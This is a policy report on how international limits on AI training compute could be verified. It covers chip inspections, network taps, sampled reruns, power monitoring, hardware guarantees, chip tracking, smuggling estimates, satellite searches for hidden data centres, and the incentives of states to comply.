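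Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, five of which use evidence from beyond the chip. The first layer uses security features built into AI chips, as in Shavit's proposal. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors, which measure quantities such as power draw. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

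Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, a violation would escape all three less than 3% of the time. In practice, some layers could fail together, since a false chip count, for example, would weaken both kinds of separate device.

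Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip layer to give the clearest view of what a chip does, but they doubt that its security would hold against a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for protecting confidential computation. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. Separate devices avoid this problem because they can be designed with security as the priority, and some can be fitted to existing chips. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their strength depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

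The six layers are meant for rules that cover thousands of chips running for months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is more demanding, because a thousand H100s can reach it in 29 days.

### Counting and sealing the chips

The first method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is site visits, in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. Tamper-evident seals can show whether anybody has opened a server between visits. MIRI thinks such inspections could begin almost immediately, because they need access rather than new technology. Inspectors learn the site's location, size and equipment, and some states will consider even this too much to reveal. The visits do not show what the chips compute, because chips serving a chatbot can look just like chips training a model.

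The chip count does, however, limit how much computing the operator can do. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with a thousand H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so an operator who can account for a tenth of them has shown that no such run took place there that month. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours, and its operator would have to account for more than 99% of them. A low limit is therefore much harder to verify at a large site, even if the site only runs finished models.

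### Committing to a record

Next, the operator has to record what its chips did and commit to that record before it knows which parts inspectors will check. It can keep the record and give inspectors only hashes of the entries. If it later changes an entry, the entry will no longer match its hash.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would make these hashes without help from the operator's AI chips. The device sits where the data centre's network meets the outside world. It overwrites parts of each packet's address information in which the operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the operator can't hide a message in their timing either. It then hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes. Optical splitters give each side a copy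 of the light in the fibre, so each can check the other's equipment and neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility.

The device records only what enters and leaves the data centre, so it could miss a prohibited training run whose results stay inside, though it would make the trained model hard to get out. The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in small variations of the text that permitted models produce. For a site where 200,000 chips all generate text, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rerunning the declared work more exactly would reduce that rate, and taps on the links between chips could let inspectors observe the training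 itself.

### Sampling the record

Checking the whole record would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose the operator disguises a prohibited run as permitted work, and the run fills 300 segments of the record. If inspectors check 1% of all segments, each disguised segment has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

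| Disguised segments | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one disguised segment when their random sample is large enough to contain three on average. The size of the whole record doesn't matter if the disguised share stays the same. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, whether it has a million records or a billion.

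Dividing the record into shorter segments also gives inspectors a better chance of catching a run with the same amount of rerunning. If each segment covers a day of the whole cluster's work, inspectors who rerun a random 1% of segments have a 25% chance of catching a 29-day run on a thousand H100s. With hourly segments, the run fills about 700 of them, and the chance rises to 99.9%.

These figures assume a complete record, because nobody can sample a segment that the operator left out. They also assume that the operator can't predict or influence which segments are selected. Cankaya and colleagues use a digital coin flip to produce random numbers for their device, and the same method could be used to select segments. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the two numbers together determine the result.

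The last assumption is that a rerun can tell false segments from honest ones. If it exposes a false segment only 80% of the time, the 95% in the first example falls to 91%. A rerun can also wrongly flag honest segments. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to match and inspectors check 10,000 a month, they will have to investigate about ten false alarms each month.

### Rerunning the work

To rerun a segment, inspectors need the code, the data, the model's weights and the random numbers that the original computation used. Operators are unlikely to hand these to a rival's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore proposes running the checks in a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have examined and which would not reveal the inputs. Purpose-built verification hardware in the operator's own data centres would supply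 the evidence. The inspectors would receive only a short answer, such as pass or fail, which could reveal little secret information. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", since the operator must be sure that nothing leaks and the inspectors that the answer is correct. The Institute for Progress describes an alternative in which a trusted AI system reads the sensitive files, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

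Even an honest rerun often gives a slightly different result. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and the other jobs running at the time. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can build up over a whole training run until the final weights differ.

Researchers have made good progress with this problem for inference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random choice switched off. The paper's own method reuses the random numbers behind the original answer and checks each token against the one the declared model would have chosen. If the operator did run the declared model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the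 few exceptions usually have only two or three plausible alternatives. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated the declared model from a compressed version of it. Checking also takes less computing time than generating, because the checker has the full answer and can process all its tokens at once. Small deviations were harder to detect when an honest operator might be using any of several kinds of chip.

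Training is harder to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The operator records the work in blocks and hashes them. The checker then reruns a block from its recorded starting state and accepts small numerical differences. Rounding errors have little time to build up within one block, but a dishonest operator could still exploit the tolerance. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun is an unsolved problem.

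Cryptography could in principle make the trusted data centre unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation took place as described and reveals nothing else about it. But generating these proofs is still too slow to be practical. For a model with 13 billion weights, one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of text generation. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, and Karvonen and colleagues report a preparatory stage that would take even longer.

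### Measuring power

A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may have done other work as well. An operator could exaggerate how long the declared work took and train a model in the time left over. Sensors on the power supply can help detect this, and they don't depend on software that the operator controls.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training is distinguishable mainly when the chip updates the weights.

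Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for spotting weight updates raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which would be a drawback even if they escaped detection.

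A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of cheating and may miss a new method. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on the declared work, including idling, and had it flag everything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would probably have to look for alarms on many linked chips at once.

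Kimpson's monitor depends on the quality of its reference recordings. If the recordings omitted a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. If they contained hidden training, it could fail to raise an alarm during later training. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know is training, but this does not expose every corrupt recording, so they would also have to supervise the recording process. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights.

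Power readings are much less useful for estimating how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. As a share of the machine's capacity, hidden work is at most the smaller of

h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation might honestly need between r_min and r_max of energy, and a hidden operation needs at least r_hidden. b covers uncertainty about idle power, and γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The first expression is the energy that the operator can explain away, and the second is the time left on the machine.

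On an Nvidia A100, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A hidden operation in a simpler number format used as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. The value of b was 0.26. The worst case for inspectors is h = 0.42, where both expressions give about 1.16. Inspectors using the meter therefore could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine can do in the declared format. This is a theoretical maximum, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

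The bound fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, in which inspectors can also rerun the declared work in the operating state they observed. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of peak capacity would still allow 10^24 operations in about two days. Power measurement can help enforce a low limit at a large site only if it also identifies the kind of work.

Power sensors reveal less than access to the code would, but researchers have worked out a model's structure from a chip's physical emissions. An operator would therefore want to control where the raw recordings go.

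### Reaching a verdict

A mismatch or an alarm may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or an incomplete reference recording. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps. They could ask for an explanation, investigate the segment or site involved, and demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, they could ask for a temporary pause of the cluster, and the parties could impose partial penalties. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

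Inspectors would also have to find out who was responsible for a violation. A customer may have deceived the cloud company that owns the chips, or a company may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If they failed to report one, that would suggest they were involved.

A clean result makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a rival put the chance of a violation at 20% before the inspection, a clean result from a check that catches 95% of violations should lower the rival's estimate to about 1%. This estimate depends on the 95% figure, which assumes a complete record and reliable reruns.

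### Restricting what the chips can do

Other methods make a prohibited run difficult or impossible, so inspectors need to know less about what the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry prompts and answers but not the much larger corrections that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment but would not see any code.

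The groups of chips have to be small enough for the training limit being enforced. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Better methods for training over slow links would let several groups work together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second processor that monitors all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. The second processors in a cluster combine their records and sign a statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train. Inspectors would not learn the exact number or see the model. If anybody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key used to sign the statements,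 and it could also destroy the chip. Both sides could examine the published design.

The processor could also enforce a limit by stopping a run. However, the enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a state that has the device and plenty of time. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

With offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed licence. The issuer needs to know which chip each licence is for and perhaps what work that chip has done. The method works even on a chip that has been moved to a secret site, unless somebody breaks the mechanism that makes the chip depend on licences. It also gives the issuer the power to switch off another country's data centres. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring several parties to approve any refusal. Baker and colleagues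 also describe a version in which the operator's own approved chips issue the licences, and inspectors can see every licence but cannot withhold one.

The simplest restriction is to shut the chips down and verify that they stay off. Inspectors would need to watch the power supply, seals and cameras, and they would learn almost nothing about the operator's work. Kimpson's experiment comes closest to a test of this. The monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the recordings of an idle chip, and it could distinguish idling from hidden training. A chip without power should be even easier to verify. Inspectors could also have the operator erase the chips' memory. In a proof of secure erasure, they send enough random data to fill the memory and ask for it back. The chip can return all the data only if it has overwritten everything else. However, a shutdown also ends all permitted uses, and it provides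 no assurance after the monitoring stops.

### What exists in late 2026

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. The Institute for Progress reported in August 2026 that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype and that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
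| Inspectors and cameras | Available now | Agreement on access |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips | Tests on large clusters and against adaptive cheats |
| Network taps | Detailed designs and a pilot under way | Working hardware and attempts to defeat it |
| Reruns of inference | Public software and a pilot under way | Trusted computers for secret models |
| Reruns of training | Protocols for recorded blocks | Detection of faked transcripts |
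| Bandwidth limits | Design that needs small changes to existing equipment | Trials in a real data centre |
| FlexHEGs | Designs | Secure enclosures and processors |
| Offline licensing | Designs | Locks that a state cannot break |
| Mutually verified data centre | Proposal | Construction and joint inspection |

The pilots come from a few groups. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR reruns on a rack of H200s. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo hosted the H200 used in both power experiments, so the evidence from them is narrow.

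Some AI chips already have Confidential Computing, a feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the feature needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

Early prototypes are cheap compared with AI data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Access to AI hardware costs more. The Institute for Progress puts a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions. It wants the US government and industry to share such clusters, offer prizes for building verification systems and for defeating them, and then build a complete verifiable data centre.

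Estimates of the time required depend on how much access the parties allow. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later the field is still at the pilot stage, though it never received the concerted effort that such estimates assume. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that the checks must protect even military secrets. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement because they would accept physical access in place of missing technology. The Institute for Progress expects that an agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down.

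## How could undeclared chips be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips outside the system. New chips come from a few factories, whereas a search for old ones may cover a whole country. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the parties only need to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

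Most drafts concentrate on monitored chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two of the four proposals with numerical limits, Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's, contain no measure for finding hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because the supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better methods of training over slow network connections could let many small sites train a model together.

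### Following new chips

Most AI chips start as patterns on silicon wafers at TSMC. Inspectors at the plant could count the wafers and the dies, the pieces of silicon cut from them. Some dies are faulty, so inspectors would also have to watch the plant destroy the rejects. They could count memory too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so eight million stacks can make at most a million Blackwells. Inspectors could make a final count at the packaging plant, which can record each chip's serial number. If the counts disagree, parts have gone missing. Outsiders can already make rough estimates of this kind, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

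Finished chips go to companies that build servers, and then to cloud companies or other buyers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional way to track them, in which employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. This is expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips. Sales records are not enough either, because chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to the server builder, before the chips reach their final owner. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore track each chip until it is installed at a monitored site, and refuse transfers outside the system by default.

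Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal signs of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method detects smuggling only after the chips have arrived, and it fails if both countries' records are false. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

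Inspectors can compare the chips installed at a destination with the chips shipped there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this in court.

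The owner could still move chips after an inspection. Location verification is meant to detect this by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and servers in known places, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore travels to a chip and back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. A chip that stops answering may be broken or stolen, and inspectors would still have to find it.

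The United States is considering such a system to enforce its export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

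On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 alone. A compute agreement would need to cover nearly all chips, including those in the United States. China would have to either trust a tool that an American company controls or help build another one.

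### Evidence from chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the scale of smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can get past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

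Epoch AI's estimate combines evidence from exports and from resale in China. Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. About nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other a group of employees of the server maker Supermicro who prosecutors say diverted $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false or overstated, and raised it because it assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion. For resale, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The export evidence gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale evidence about 700,000.

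Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used parts of the think tank's model for its own resale estimate. The share of smuggling that investigators detect is largely a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

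Newer cases, still under investigation, suggest that the trade continued. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man who they say sent more than $300 million of servers to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. According to El Español, Reuters has reported that a former Megaspeed executive arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies.

These losses occurred when chips were not fully tracked from the factory and the buyers' government was not helping to prevent the losses. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors, smugglers would find it harder to sell the chips. But a government that secretly cheated would have more resources than smugglers and could protect its suppliers.

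China's first declaration would also need to include the chips already smuggled into the country. Even if China declared 99% of Epoch AI's central estimate of their number, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 4.4 days at 40% of peak speed.

### Chips made in China

Inspectors at TSMC would not see chips designed by Huawei and made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but just over 1% of Huawei's output would supply a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

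Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore need access mainly to known Chinese plants. Counting high-bandwidth memory would not be enough, since about 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use a more common type of memory. Epoch AI expects another 430,000 to use memory from Huawei's stockpile of Samsung parts and memory smuggled in 2025. Parts left over when an agreement began could be made into chips that the factory records do not cover, so the parties would have to declare stocks of parts as well as finished chips.

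Domestic production may become easier to track as foreign stocks run out. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026, which would leave it more dependent on memory from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, and on further smuggling.

### Tracing chips already sold

For older chips, the parties would start by comparing each other's declarations with sales records. Delay makes this harder. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a year's delay would more than double the stock of untracked chips.

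In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many existing AI chips outsiders could trace. They found that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Another 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers. The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's world total in that unit is about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

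The bound is uncertain because most of the data are estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies and checks the result against their capital spending. In April 2026 it found that it had overcounted the chips held by unidentified owners by about a million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog*. That error was as large as the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain untraced. Governments could get more accurate figures by requiring companies to hand over invoices and serial numbers.

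Tracing a chip to its owner does not locate it. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, Epoch AI had identified sites containing 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, its coverage had reached 46% of global AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that public data on Chinese clusters are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

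China would also have to search for hidden American chips, and the larger American stock makes that task harder. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the world stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 1% of the American share would be about 145,000. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how either government would check the other's domestic enforcement.

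A chip's owner may also not be its user. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres. These arrangements have generally been legal under US rules. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

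ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the compute available to China. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million, but conceded that the method involved guesswork and that both figures could be wrong.

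Rented chips are hidden from a compute agreement only if the data centre that houses them is also hidden. A data centre in a member state would face the same checks as any other declared site, and the agreement could require its operator to identify its customers. A country outside the agreement could rent chips to a member that wanted to exceed the limit, so the Scher draft restricts access to cloud services in such countries.

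The United States is moving towards tighter control of chips. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other South-East Asian countries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote use of chips.

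### Searching for data centres

If records no longer show where chips went, the parties can look for the buildings that might house them. Epoch AI's analysts start from news, company statements and building permits, then examine satellite images. Modern AI data centres usually have large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation that connects them to the grid. When the analysts knew only that Amazon had sites somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images for cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

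Cooling equipment also helps show how much computing a site can support. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates are wrong when it misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its first model produced an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images with company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

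Smaller sites are harder to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that its large cooling plant would look odd on such a small building, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the computers fit in a 12-metre container and have no distinctive equipment outside.

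Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above 10 megawatts. Their evidence comes from a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

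The limit may also be too optimistic for some large sites. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

A limit in megawatts also corresponds to different amounts of compute for different chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 10 megawatts supports only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips are therefore easier to find than Nvidia's, because they use more power for the same amount of computing. Newer Nvidia chips do more work per megawatt. If they became five times as efficient as the H100, a 10-megawatt site would hold 50,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours.

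Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. They estimated 10,000 to 30,000 at 0.1 megawatts, about as much power as millions of ordinary businesses each use. Inspectors would also need help from local utilities, whose records cover only the power they supply.

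All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. Concealment can weaken the visible signs and the electricity evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide, but stress that nobody has studied the question well.

### Suppliers, intelligence and whistleblowers

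Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres, because a cluster needs many specialised components besides AI chips. Inspectors could also check declared data centres for hidden rooms and visit suspect sites found through satellite images or informants.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, but a training cluster exchanges most of its data internally, so interception may reveal little. Instruments that detect sound, vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

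Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still be useful even if a state spread its training over many small clusters. A small site still needs people to buy, install and run its chips, though fewer than a large one. None of the published estimates covers how likely these people would be to report the site.

### How much could a hidden site train?

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessments with the time each site would need at 40% of peak speed.

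| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power draw | Detection from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Likely if not disguised | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very likely if not disguised | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

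Satellites would be of little help in enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in the Scher draft, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could violate it and would look much like any other commercial building. To rule out such a site from sales records alone, the parties would have to account for all but 1,000 of about 20 million H100-equivalents, or all but one in 20,000. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone has a range more than a million wide. Enforcing a limit this low would therefore depend on cooperative declarations, thorough tracking and people who report violations, and some cheating might still go undetected.

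A limit of 10^25 FLOP is also difficult to enforce. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is near the smallest size that satellites can find, and it could finish a prohibited run in 29 days. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the site during construction, when the owner clears land and installs cooling equipment, than during the run.

A hidden site would need roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run within a year. It would draw about 100 megawatts, and other governments would have months to find it after the run started. The parties could also tolerate much larger gaps in their records, since 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of the world's total. Detection would be harder if a state could split the run across ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, because each site would be easier to hide.

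## What would make a party comply, and how could it leave?

A party has reason to comply if it expects cheating to cost more than it brings. Let G be what the party gains, compared with complying, if it cheats undetected. Let L be what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they do. The party complies if

pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G / (G + L)

If a party gains G = 10 by cheating undetected and loses L = 20 if caught, the probability of detection p must exceed one third to deter it. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain to expose it, as long as the loss is large compared with the gain.

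Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar figure from a fuller model of a pause between two AI powers. In the main example, which uses illustrative values, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a country that cheated at that detection rate would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that fears even one successful breach would want a much higher chance of detection.

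### How large is the gain from cheating?

Cheating on an AI compute limit could gain a party far more than building a few illegal warships, because a lead in AI might decide the whole rivalry. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that the first country to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, and go on to economic and military dominance. If the loss from being caught (L) stays at 20 and the gain from undetected cheating (G) rises to 100, the probability of detection (p) must exceed 83% to make compliance the better choice. If G is 1,000, p must exceed 98%, and nobody has shown that inspectors could find hidden chips that reliably.

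G may also be smaller. Delaney points out that even a superintelligent system might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, which would leave a rival able to retaliate. A country that is behind may also be able to steal or imitate its rival's models, which would prevent a decisive lead.

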